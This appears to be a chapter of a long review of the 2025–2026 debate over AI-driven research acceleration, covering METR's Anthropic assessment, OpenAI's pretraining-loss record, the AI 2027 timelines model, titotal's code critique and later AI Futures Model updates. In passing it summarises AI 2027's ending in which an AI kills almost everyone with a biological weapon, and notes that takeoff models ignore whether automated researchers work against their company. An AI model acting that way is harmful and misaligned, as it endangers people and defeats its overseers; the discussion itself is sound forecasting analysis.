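In November 2026, METR published the debate's first detailed evidence from a leading company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on access that outsiders rarely get. METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up roughly twofold, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speedup.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considered what this implied for each stage of the loop. More capable AI had added much more research labor than he had expected, and extra research effort also seemed to produce somewhat more progress. On November 12 he wrote that, for the middle stage, from labor to total effort, the evidence ruled out the strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse, because labor had sped up progress while compute growth had not accelerated. Six days later he revised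 this to say that the evidence counted against the most extreme bottleneck view but did not test the ones he found more plausible, in which compute limits the speedup to several times today's pace. He was right to soften the claim, because someone who believes in bottlenecks could expect a twofold speedup on the way up, given a σ of 0.7 and a ceiling of five.

AI may not be the main cause of even the twofold speedup. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. In Tadepalli's equation, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling both doubles progress, but doubling labor alone multiplies it by only 1.46. Allowing for the extra compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80 percent to less than 50 percent.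 Davidson's argument from compute doesn't answer this, because it concerns compute for training runs, not for experiments.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has run since 2024, nostalgebraist doubts that a loop is needed to explain the speedup. On the ECI, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. After its one speedup, each company's scores followed a roughly straight line. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. A self-sustaining loop should steepen the line more than once, so the next year or two of scores should help settle the question.

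Readers of the METR report drew very different conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, made the most dramatic extrapolation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive projection reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson thought the outcome was still uncertain. They could disagree that widely after reading the same evidence because whether the acceleration compounds again depends on r, which can't be determined from a single twofold speedup.

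### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Later that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published a second piece of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It was the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. Pachocki wanted AI developers to adopt this measure as a common yardstick for safety standards. OpenAI had tested 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on the same set of the company's own code.

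Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to these data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The usual scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. The acceleration looks roughly as an early software loop would, and it happened in the year when AI began to do a large share of the research.

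gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. gw points out that OpenAI had by most accounts failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years. Around March 2026, it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and began using compute it previously couldn't. gw doesn't insist that this happened but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

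The data fit that account well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The slow line therefore covers a period when OpenAI was stuck, and "seven times faster" compares its recovery with its worst stretch. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape may be a measurement artifact, and OpenAI concedes that the set of test code is small.

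Loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. When Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he stressed that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write working code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. The discrepancy ran the other way in 2026, when the loss broke from its trend but the capability indexes didn't. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports METR's explanation, still only a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use long outputs.

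Even a perfect measure of progress wouldn't be enough to estimate r, which also depends on research inputs. If algorithms improve seven times as fast because research inputs are also growing seven times as fast, r hasn't changed. To estimate r from the new data, somebody outside OpenAI would need to know how much labor, compute and AI assistance went into each model, and the loss record doesn't include that.

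### What the equations settled and what they left out

Davidson's two posts show how the debate had improved since 2008. He could name the stage of the loop where new evidence had changed his mind and the stage where it hadn't, and when he overstated one of them, he could correct it without changing the rest. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky had nothing comparable to revise. Forecasters could also estimate the probability of something close to takeoff. In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 percent.

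But only a few companies have the data needed to estimate r. Cunningham and colleagues published a list of what they would need, including how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies and how spending divides between staff, experiments and AI assistance. They found no public data on the last of these. METR was allowed to examine internal evidence, but Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Outsiders can now identify the missing data but can't obtain it.

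Other disagreements became differences in the choice of equation, which are harder for most readers to see. The clearest case is how Whitfill and Wu's two models treat the size of an experiment. The choice of equation also affects the old argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky about whether economic output is a fair measure of AI. Most of the models use a single number for AI's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues also try a version with two, a narrow ability to improve algorithms and a broad ability to do other work. Only the narrow ability appears in the condition for acceleration, so AI research could accelerate while the economy hardly changes, roughly as Yudkowsky feared. The model with one number can't produce that outcome for any value of r.

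They make a similar point about how long an acceleration could last. If AI improves only one of two necessary parts of training, an apparent explosion could be a spurt that ends when the other part takes up most of the resources. A model can show this only if the modeler chooses to separate the two parts.

These equations leave out much of the 2008 debate. Hanson and Yudkowsky wanted to know whether one AI would get far ahead of everyone else and what it would do with that advantage. A model with one quantity called "AI capability" doesn't represent rivals, what an AI system is trying to achieve, or whether anyone could switch it off. The models also mostly omit politics. GATE's users can add policies, but Cunningham and colleagues leave politics to the discussion after their calculation, where they report that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the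 first three months of 2026, and that a faster takeoff would leave less time for safeguards against misaligned AI. An r of 2 produces the same curve whether the automated researchers are loyal to the company or working against it, and whether or not a government closes the data center in the third month.

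## AI 2027's timeline forecast and the critic who read its code

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a story based on its views on timelines and takeoff. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over the company's programming in early 2027. By about the end of that year, the AI is far better than the best humans at every intellectual task. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China, and in 2030 its AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, and its AI turns out to share human goals.

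Daniel Kokotajlo led the project, and Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The team also published several research supplements. For one of them, *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) worked with the forecasting company FutureSearch to estimate when AI would be able to take over the programming. They released their simulation code, and the project offered to pay people who found mistakes.

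### The year in the title

The title looks like the authors' best guess. Some of their models did have 2027 as the median, but their all-things-considered medians were all later. These are the figures for the takeover of programming, which happens in March 2027 in the story:

| Forecast of April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time-horizon model | 2027 | 2027 | – |
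| Benchmarks-and-gaps model | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| All-things-considered view | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The last row adjusts for things the models leave out, such as geopolitics. The authors' modal, or most likely, year was 2027. A forecast can peak in 2027 and still have a much later median if it has a long tail of late dates. Lifland's 80 percent range, for example, ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

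The story's date didn't come from the simulation either. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland explained that the team started writing in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median was 2027. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but the team kept the original date because moving the plot back a year would have been a lot of work. The timelines forecast came late in the project, and Lifland described it as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. Working on it also helped move Lifland's median for AGI from the mid-2030s to about 2031.

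### The milestone and the two methods

Lifland and Jurkovic called their milestone a superhuman coder. A company has one when it can use 5 percent of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. A company with 100 engineers would have 3,000 agents, doing as much coding as 90,000 copies of its best engineer. The definition requires the agents to write the code for experiments, but not to decide which experiments are worth running.

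The time-horizon method extends METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had an 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning it succeeded at 80 percent of tasks that take a skilled person about that long. METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but every 3.5 months from 2024 onward. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

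Steady doubling is a straight line on METR's logarithmic graph, and the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls a straight line a great place for a forecast to start. But Lifland gave steady doubling only a 45 percent chance, and Jurkovic gave it 50 percent. Lifland gave 45 percent and Jurkovic 40 percent to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Both gave 10 percent to doublings that get slower.

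They also disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's central estimate was six weeks of human work, while Lifland's was ten years, partly because real projects are harder than METR's tidy test tasks. Counting 2,000 working hours in a year, the waits from early 2025 are:

| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
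| 6 weeks (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

The choice of curve therefore matters more than an eightyfold disagreement about the target, at least if the doublings do get shorter. The forecasters then added about four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release.

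They also assumed that AI would speed up the research. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic guessed 5.5 times. The simulation phased in this speedup gradually, which is how even Lifland's ten-year target produced a median in August 2027.

The benchmarks-and-gaps method, which Lifland trusted more, begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best human on it, then how many months of progress, at the pace of 2024, separated that AI from a superhuman coder:

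| Gap still to cross (median, in months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests or feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialist skills of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

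FutureSearch's medians add up to about 75 months and Lifland's to about 43. The largest part of the difference is the 12 extra months FutureSearch allows for working without feedback, so anyone trying to reconcile the two forecasts should start there. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz explained FutureSearch's later date and called the other authors' forecasts excellently done. Because the forecasters used the same model, they could see what they disagreed about even though their dates were years apart.

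However, these numbers are guesses about systems nobody had built. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that forecasters are bad at listing the abilities a job requires, and tend to discover new gaps after AI has crossed the old ones. The respondent said that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real job, but conceded that people once thought an AI that could play chess could do everything else.

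### Infinity in 45 months

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist by profession, published a long critique based on reading the simulation's code. titotal's main target was the curve with shrinking doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time, the total is:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + ... = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

This is the time for all the doublings there could ever be. After 45 months, around the end of 2028, the time horizon is infinite. Neither the starting horizon nor the required one appears in the calculation, so changing them hardly matters. Here is Lifland's ten-year target again, with a second starting point that no real AI has ever had:

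| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 16 | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

Making the starting AI 60 billion times worse delays the forecast arrival date by less than eight months. A Reddit user had tried this in the actual simulation, using a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The median moved to 2035 because about half the runs assumed that the horizon doubles at a steady rate, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

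*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, a reply from December 2025, argues that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. The team thought the doubling time depended on how capable the AI already is, so a much weaker AI should start with a much longer one. By that rule, an AI starting at 15 nanoseconds would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This removes the absurd result, but users had to know the rule because the code didn't apply it.

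The forecasters fixed the 10 percent in their Monte Carlo simulation, even though they drew most of the other inputs at random from wide ranges. If each doubling instead takes 5 percent less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months. At 15 percent, it does so after 30 months.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave two main reasons for expecting shorter doublings. One was the recent speedup in METR's data, which they acknowledged came from only a few data points. The other was that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this was true for people and doubted it even more for AI, which learns from examples and has far more examples of short tasks than long ones.

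The forecasters had also mentioned a third reason, that companies were releasing new models sooner after building them. titotal showed that this instead means progress has been slower than the release dates suggest. If a company used to hold a model back for seven months and now holds it back for one, its release dates are closer together than the dates it finished building the models. The forecasters agreed and dropped the argument.

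The December reply makes a better case for the curve. By METR's measure, an AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible after a finite amount of progress, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point. The team also argued that long tasks mostly require planning and noticing mistakes, skills that carry over from one long task to another, while short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge.

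Both arguments are reasonable, but they don't establish that the speedup had begun at 15 minutes or that 10 percent was the right rate. titotal also pointed out that the curve becomes strange near the end, where it goes from tasks of a thousand working years to tasks of ten thousand in only about five weeks. The model counts AI's help with research separately, so this leap has to come from five weeks of ordinary work by a company, with hardly any new computing power or data.

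### Running the simulation backwards

titotal also ran the model into the past, which the authors hadn't done before publishing. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66 percent faster than in 2022 because of help from AI. Jurkovic had estimated in the same document that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 percent faster.

titotal blamed an unjustified equation. When the authors looked into it, they found a bug. They had meant the boost from AI, the part of the research speed above 1, to grow by a constant factor as AI moved towards a superhuman coder. In the code, the whole speed grew that way. With a speed of 1.1 in 2025 and 8.5 at the end:

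| Position on the way to a superhuman coder | Research speed in the code | Research speed as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same distance before 2025 as halfway is after it | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 2025 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Halfway | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| Superhuman coder | 8.50 | 8.50 |

A speed of 0.40 is impossible under the authors' definition, in which 1 means research with no AI help. The error was easy to see only in the speeds for past dates, because for future dates 3.06 looks no stranger than 1.87. Fixing it made the median date in Lifland's time-horizon model nine months later.

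The fix also weakened another of titotal's objections, that the shrinking-doublings curve matched METR's older data badly. Most of the mismatch came from the bug, though the team admitted that the corrected curve's much better fit was largely luck.

### A fit nobody used and a graph from nowhere

For the benchmarks-and-gaps method, Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and predicted from it that AI would match the best human in 2026. titotal found that the simulation did not include this calculation and instead used date ranges that each forecaster had entered by hand. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

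The authors replied that the curve had informed their judgment and that they had included the ranges in the write-up. titotal retracted an earlier claim that the ranges were missing. Forecasters are entitled to overrule a curve, but a reader who sees a fitted curve beside a simulation will naturally assume that the simulation uses it. The team later agreed that the RE-Bench step had little point, attributed it to time pressure, and removed the step from the replacement model.

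The best-known graph, on the *AI 2027* website, had a similar problem. It showed METR's data with a curve rising steeply to a superhuman coder in early 2027. According to the caption, each doubling gets 15 percent easier, but the model used 10 percent. The model also hadn't produced the curve, which Lifland had meant as a rough illustration. Kokotajlo and Alexander nevertheless shared versions of the graph and pointed out that new AI systems were landing near the line. Long after the critique, the team discovered that another bug had kept the curve from matching its caption.

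In its defense, the team pointed out that the drawn curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so new systems would have looked like stronger support for the forecast if the team had used the real output. That may be right, but people who saw the graph on Twitter could not tell which curve they were comparing the data with.

The problem would have remained even with a correct graph. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's eleven data points, and they fit almost equally well. Yet one curve becomes infinite by 2030, while the other predicts a time horizon of a few months for that year. The team liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have been suitable for their own blog.

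### What the criticism changed

titotal was not the first outsider to find something. Peter Johnson, who never wrote a big post about it, had already suggested or inspired a set of changes that Lifland made in May 2025. These are the main effects on Lifland's time-horizon model:

| Change | Shift in the median |
| --- | --- |
| Allowing for diminishing returns to research (May) | 13 months later |
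| Making shrinking doublings less likely at first and more likely at longer horizons (May) | 5 months later |
| Allowing for uncertainty about software's share of progress (May) | 3 months later |
| Giving the 10 percent a range (May) | 1 month later |
| Fixing the research-speed bug (December) | 9 months later |

In May, the forecast's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the bug fix moved it to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent. The project paid Johnson and titotal $500 each.

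Leaving out a range around the 10 percent, which titotal thought was "crazy", had very little effect on the median, though it can still greatly affect the earliest and latest dates. The largest correction was to a structural assumption about how quickly research gets harder, which receives much less attention in the public argument.

Lifland first replied that the critique wouldn't significantly move the overall median, but later crossed that out and wrote that it plausibly would. He nevertheless grew more confident in superexponential growth. By December the team thought it should have given such growth a probability of more than 45 percent, and Lifland later put it at about 90 percent. When he estimated how the difficulty of doublings changes with task length, he tried not to look at what his answers implied for the model. They suggested that the curve was too aggressive for short tasks,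 but he kept its form because he hadn't found a better one that was as simple.

The criticism corrected the arithmetic and moved the forecast date more than two years later, but the main person it criticized became more confident in the disputed assumption. He had better arguments by then, which were also public, so he wasn't necessarily being stubborn. The disagreement had always been about judgment, so checking the code could not settle it.

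### Is a bad model better than none?

titotal wanted people to stop basing life decisions on the forecast, and thought a model needed either a strong theoretical basis or a good match with existing data before anyone relied on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, answered that this is the standard of physics, and that people have to make decisions about the future whether or not a model meets it. He agreed with many of the specific points, especially that the model should have included more uncertainty. He thought they changed the likely date but not the basic picture.

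Zvi also pursued a puzzle that titotal had only called weird. In one method, Lifland and Jurkovic differed by a factor of about eighty on the horizon a superhuman coder needs, but in the other they gave the same median, about half a month, for the first milestone. Zvi asked how those beliefs fit together. The milestones aren't identical, so the answers need not conflict, but his question is a good example of what readers can ask when forecasters publish their parameters.

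Lifland defended the forecast as the "least bad" model of timelines available. He published it so that readers could see where the dates in *AI 2027* came from and criticize them, and so that other researchers could build something better. In the December reply he added the example of law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over a decades-long career. Someone who ignores AGI when deciding whether to go is in effect assuming that it is far away.

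*The practical value of flawed models* takes a similar view, although its author distrusted the shrinking doublings enough to set their probability to about zero when trying out the code. The essay argues that doing nothing is also a bet. A talented student who drops out to work on AI safety will probably be fine if AGI is decades away, whereas a society that ignores short timelines could be badly unprepared. The author doubts that any one plan for policy work can be good for every timeline. Someone who expects AGI in a few years might ally with the current administration, while someone who expects it in 30 might spend years building expertise. The author also concedes that overreacting in policy work could do more harm than underreacting, for example by damaging people's credibility.

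None of this shows that a poor formal model is better than no model. A commenter under titotal's critique argued that if forecasters choose a very sensitive function and then pick inputs that feel right, they might as well draw the graph by hand. The commenter was willing to learn from the authors' intuitions but considered them a different kind of evidence from a trend. Zvi agreed that being the least bad model isn't enough, though he thought this one was good enough to be useful.

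The model mixed both kinds of evidence, but a reader could have separated them with a much simpler calculation. If METR's seven-month doubling time stays constant and AI doesn't speed up research, the trend reaches Jurkovic's target in about 2031 and Lifland's in about 2035. Moving those dates forward to 2027 requires using the faster recent trend, assuming that each doubling takes less time than the last, and assuming that AI speeds up research. Presented this way, the forecast is still informative, and readers wouldn't mistake it for a measurement. A model can be worse than no model if it hides these assumptions from people who would otherwise have recognized the forecast as an opinion.

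In the discussion of the critique, Lifland wrote that he was hesitant to add a prominent warning about how many of the inputs were judgment calls, because outsiders might then dismiss a forecast he considered informative. He admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. The warning, added in December, says that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### The reach of the story and of the corrections

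By then *AI 2027* had a large audience. Within weeks of publication, the team reported almost a million visitors to the website and 166,000 viewers for an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Its members had given talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization. A YouTube video about the scenario had millions of views by June.

The critique might not exist without that attention. titotal had planned to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail, and looked at the code only because the story kept spreading. The economist Tyler Cowen praised the critique and took it as proof that warnings about AI need traditional peer review. Zvi replied, "This is the peer! This is the review!" He has a point, since titotal ran the code and journal referees often don't. But referees review papers before publication. Hundreds of people had reviewed drafts of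 the scenario, and the bug that shifted the forecast by nine months still reached the public.

The critique did well among people who already followed the subject. Zvi counted 273 points for it on the forum LessWrong and 213 on the Effective Altruism Forum, both more than any of his own posts had received. Votes and views aren't comparable, but nothing suggests that the corrections reached anywhere near millions of people. The team waited until November 2025 to add a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been the most likely year and that their medians were later, and published its full reply a month after that.

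The team objects that few people can have been misled by the timelines model's equations, because the story went viral and the model didn't. That is probably true. But Lifland acknowledged that Alexander and others had sometimes cited the length of the supplementary research as a reason to take the scenario seriously, so people who never opened the supplement could still be impressed that it existed.

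Lifland told AXRP that the reaction was mostly positive and that many people had rightly become more open to AGI arriving soon. He was disappointed that so few had built on the scenario with good alternatives. He also said that people had focused on the exact year more than the team expected, partly because of the scenario's name.

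## The AI Futures Model: revisions in 2026 and a test of a proposed waiting period

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the timelines model behind *AI 2027* with the AI Futures Model. It covers both timelines and takeoff, and anyone can change its parameters on a public website. The team said at the start that only some of the parameter values came from data and the rest were intuitive guesses.

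### How the model works

| Stage | What AI takes over | Milestone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Coding | Automated Coder: the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| 2 | Research taste | Superhuman AI Researcher: the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| 3 | Everything else | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work, followed by superintelligence |

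Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The AI Futures Model differs in structure mainly by including it, unlike earlier takeoff models, which mostly counted researchers and computers.

For the first stage, the team extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons and guessed how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. The trend depends on effective compute rather than time, so the Automated Coder's predicted arrival date changes if companies buy fewer chips or if AI speeds up the research. In the second stage, AI gradually replaces the researchers whose research taste is worse than its own. Lifland's central estimate was that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as a typical researcher does.

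By the third stage, faster coding adds little, because the company has far more code to test than computers to test it on. What happens next depends largely on two quantities. Each time software doubles in efficiency, further progress takes 2^β times as much research effort, because the easy ideas are gone. But the AI is also more capable, and its better taste makes each experiment 2^m times as valuable. If taste is the only thing improving:

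time for the next doubling of research speed ÷ time for the last one = 2^(β/m − 1)

Progress keeps accelerating if m is larger than β, which the team calls a "taste-only singularity". The ratio m/β corresponds to r in the earlier takeoff models. Lifland's median values were 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m. Each doubling in efficiency therefore makes research 24 percent harder but taste only 19 percent better, so each doubling of research speed takes about 20 percent longer than the one before. In the takeoff model for *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30 percent less time than the one before.

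The central case had changed from an explosion to a slowdown, although m was still above β in 38 percent of the runs. A slowdown in this sense doesn't rule out superintelligence, because a company can keep buying chips.

### Five years later, mostly because of the equations

With its inputs at their median values, the *AI 2027* time-horizon model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model put it in December 2031. The team divided the five years roughly as follows:

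| Change | Effect on the date |
| --- | --- |
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years later |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year later |
| Slower growth in the company's computing power and staff | 1 year later |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year later |

If the old model used steady doublings, its date was September 2028 and the gap shrinks to a little over three years. The team therefore described the shift as three to five years. Part of that shift repeats corrections to the old model that outsiders had already prompted in 2025.

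The team attributed more of the change in its views to better modeling than to new evidence about AI. This is a good argument for writing a forecast down, because the team could find the faulty parts and say how much each had affected the result. It also shows that a structure chosen by a few people had shifted the forecast by several years, while the simulation's published ranges came from varying the parameters within that structure.

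The forecasters' own estimates changed less than their model's. Lifland's all-things-considered median moved from 2030 to mid 2032 and Kokotajlo's from 2028 to about 2030, though the new medians are for a slightly easier milestone. Lifland had already added more than a year to the old model's output to allow for mistakes he couldn't name, and he now thought that adjustment had been right.

### When the forecasters overruled the model

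Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He again adjusted the result, moving the median to mid 2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors and a possible shortage of training data. He also moved the date by which he was 90 percent confident it would arrive from 2062 to 2085. He adjusted less for unknown errors than before because the team had tested the new model better.

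Kokotajlo had the opposite problem. He felt intuitively that full automation of coding couldn't be more than five years away, given how much had happened in the previous five. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong, mostly followed the model, and then added a year for caution. He also had private information that pointed to somewhat earlier dates, which he planned to revisit within a few months. One author's published number therefore included a correction for undiscovered errors, and the other's left out private evidence. Both disclosed this, which forecasters writing in prose usually don't do, but no slider on the website corresponds to either adjustment.

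Kokotajlo showed how much one contested choice changed his forecast. When he replaced shrinking doubling times with constant ones, his date for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also used the faster trend of recent years, with a doubling about every four months, the date moved back to 2030. He thought disputes over how to build the model mattered more for takeoff at that point than evidence about the parameters.

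Some readers found the model hard to check. One commenter couldn't find all the equations in one place, had an AI system assemble them, and complained that there were so many parameters that readers had to trust whoever had estimated them. The commenter also thought it was "complete overkill" to require a time horizon of three years, let alone 125, for AI to take over most coding. Kokotajlo agreed about the 125 years and said that was a large part of why his own figure was lower.

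### From time horizons to speedups

The first revision came in April, when the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. New AI systems had stayed on the fast trend, so the two forecasters shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months. It reflected his judgment about what a horizon means, which METR's data could not determine.

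In August the team stopped relying on time horizons alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained that nobody knew which time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon did, and that people disagreed strongly about the shape of the curve. They added two anchors: the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They preferred coding uplift, which Kokotajlo had written in December that he would rather extrapolate if the data existed.

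The simplest version of the uplift forecast has three inputs. It takes the part of the speedup above 1, assumes that this doubles at a steady rate, and counts the months until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's estimates were a speedup of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required speedup of 20x. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one input at a time gives:

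| Input changed | Months to an Automated Coder |
| --- | --- |
| None (Kokotajlo's estimates) | 21 |
| Required speedup of 32x, as in the full model | 25 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months, from surveys of Anthropic's staff | 15 |
| Present speedup of 4x, from the same surveys | 13 |
| Present speedup of 1.04x, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 |

The required level, which caused many problems with time horizons, now hardly matters. The biggest uncertainty is how much AI was speeding up engineers at the time. This is an improvement over arguing about the shape of a curve in 2029, because someone could in principle measure the speedup.

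The team had replaced time horizons with a more relevant quantity, but the measurements of it were less reliable. METR measures time horizons by giving AI systems tasks, while the figure of 4x is an average of what Anthropic's employees reported about themselves. An earlier METR study had found that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them. A later one produced the range of 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought that was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

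Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date, which he took as some reason for more confidence. He said he had guessed the parameters without working out the results in his head. But the team acknowledged that they might have been "subconsciously biased" towards parameters that confirmed their existing views. They had tried to set the parameters before seeing the results, though Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results when he set his uplift parameters. The calculation in the table takes a minute, and someone who has long expected automated coding in about 2028 may have a fair sense of which inputs give that date. Agreement between three methods is weaker evidence when one person has supplied the guesses for all of them.

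### What the August work turned up

The team discovered that its members hadn't been forecasting the same thing. Their documentation implied that they were predicting when the milestones would actually happen, allowing for government intervention and other deliberate slowdowns. But they hadn't thought much about it, and some had explicitly assumed that nothing would slow the companies down. From August, all the forecasts described development at the fastest technically feasible pace. For months before that, readers could have compared Lifland's median with Kokotajlo's without knowing whether both were predicting the same thing. The model's equations and parameters wouldn't have revealed the difference, because it lay in what each forecaster meant by a predicted date.

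The team also discovered a problem in the model's structure. In the earlier version, a better algorithm made the company's AI more capable at once, but in reality the company first has to train a new model with it. That delay matters a great deal in a takeoff that is supposed to last months, though it hardly matters while progress takes years. When the team began to simulate the leading company's training runs explicitly, very fast takeoffs became less likely in the model.

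Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecasts for the first time in August, suspected that the model still omitted other steps that researchers can't rush, so he imposed a minimum takeoff of six months on a quarter of his runs. He also cut the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent because he felt the output was too confident.

The August update also compared *AI 2027*'s predictions with events. Progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures and how the team averaged them. At 75 percent, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid 2027. The April estimate was about 65 percent, but the team had since dropped some older predictions, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

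The average combined very different results. Revenue had matched or exceeded the story's predictions, while the speedup of AI research was far behind. A critic of the April grade had complained that it was based mostly on benchmark scores and data centers, and that by the team's own estimate the speedup was only 17 percent of what the story had predicted. This objection is serious because the whole plot depends on the speedup. The team also recorded some clear misses. For instance, China's government had not merged the country's AI projects, and a survey showed no rise in public attention to AI.

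### A result the model had called very unlikely

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the August forecasts, which were less than three months old. It converted METR's findings at Anthropic into a 1.7x speedup from AI alone. METR had attributed about 80 percent of a twofold acceleration to AI, and on a logarithmic scale 80 percent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The update put this speedup five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, although in August the speedup had been one of the story's worst-graded predictions.

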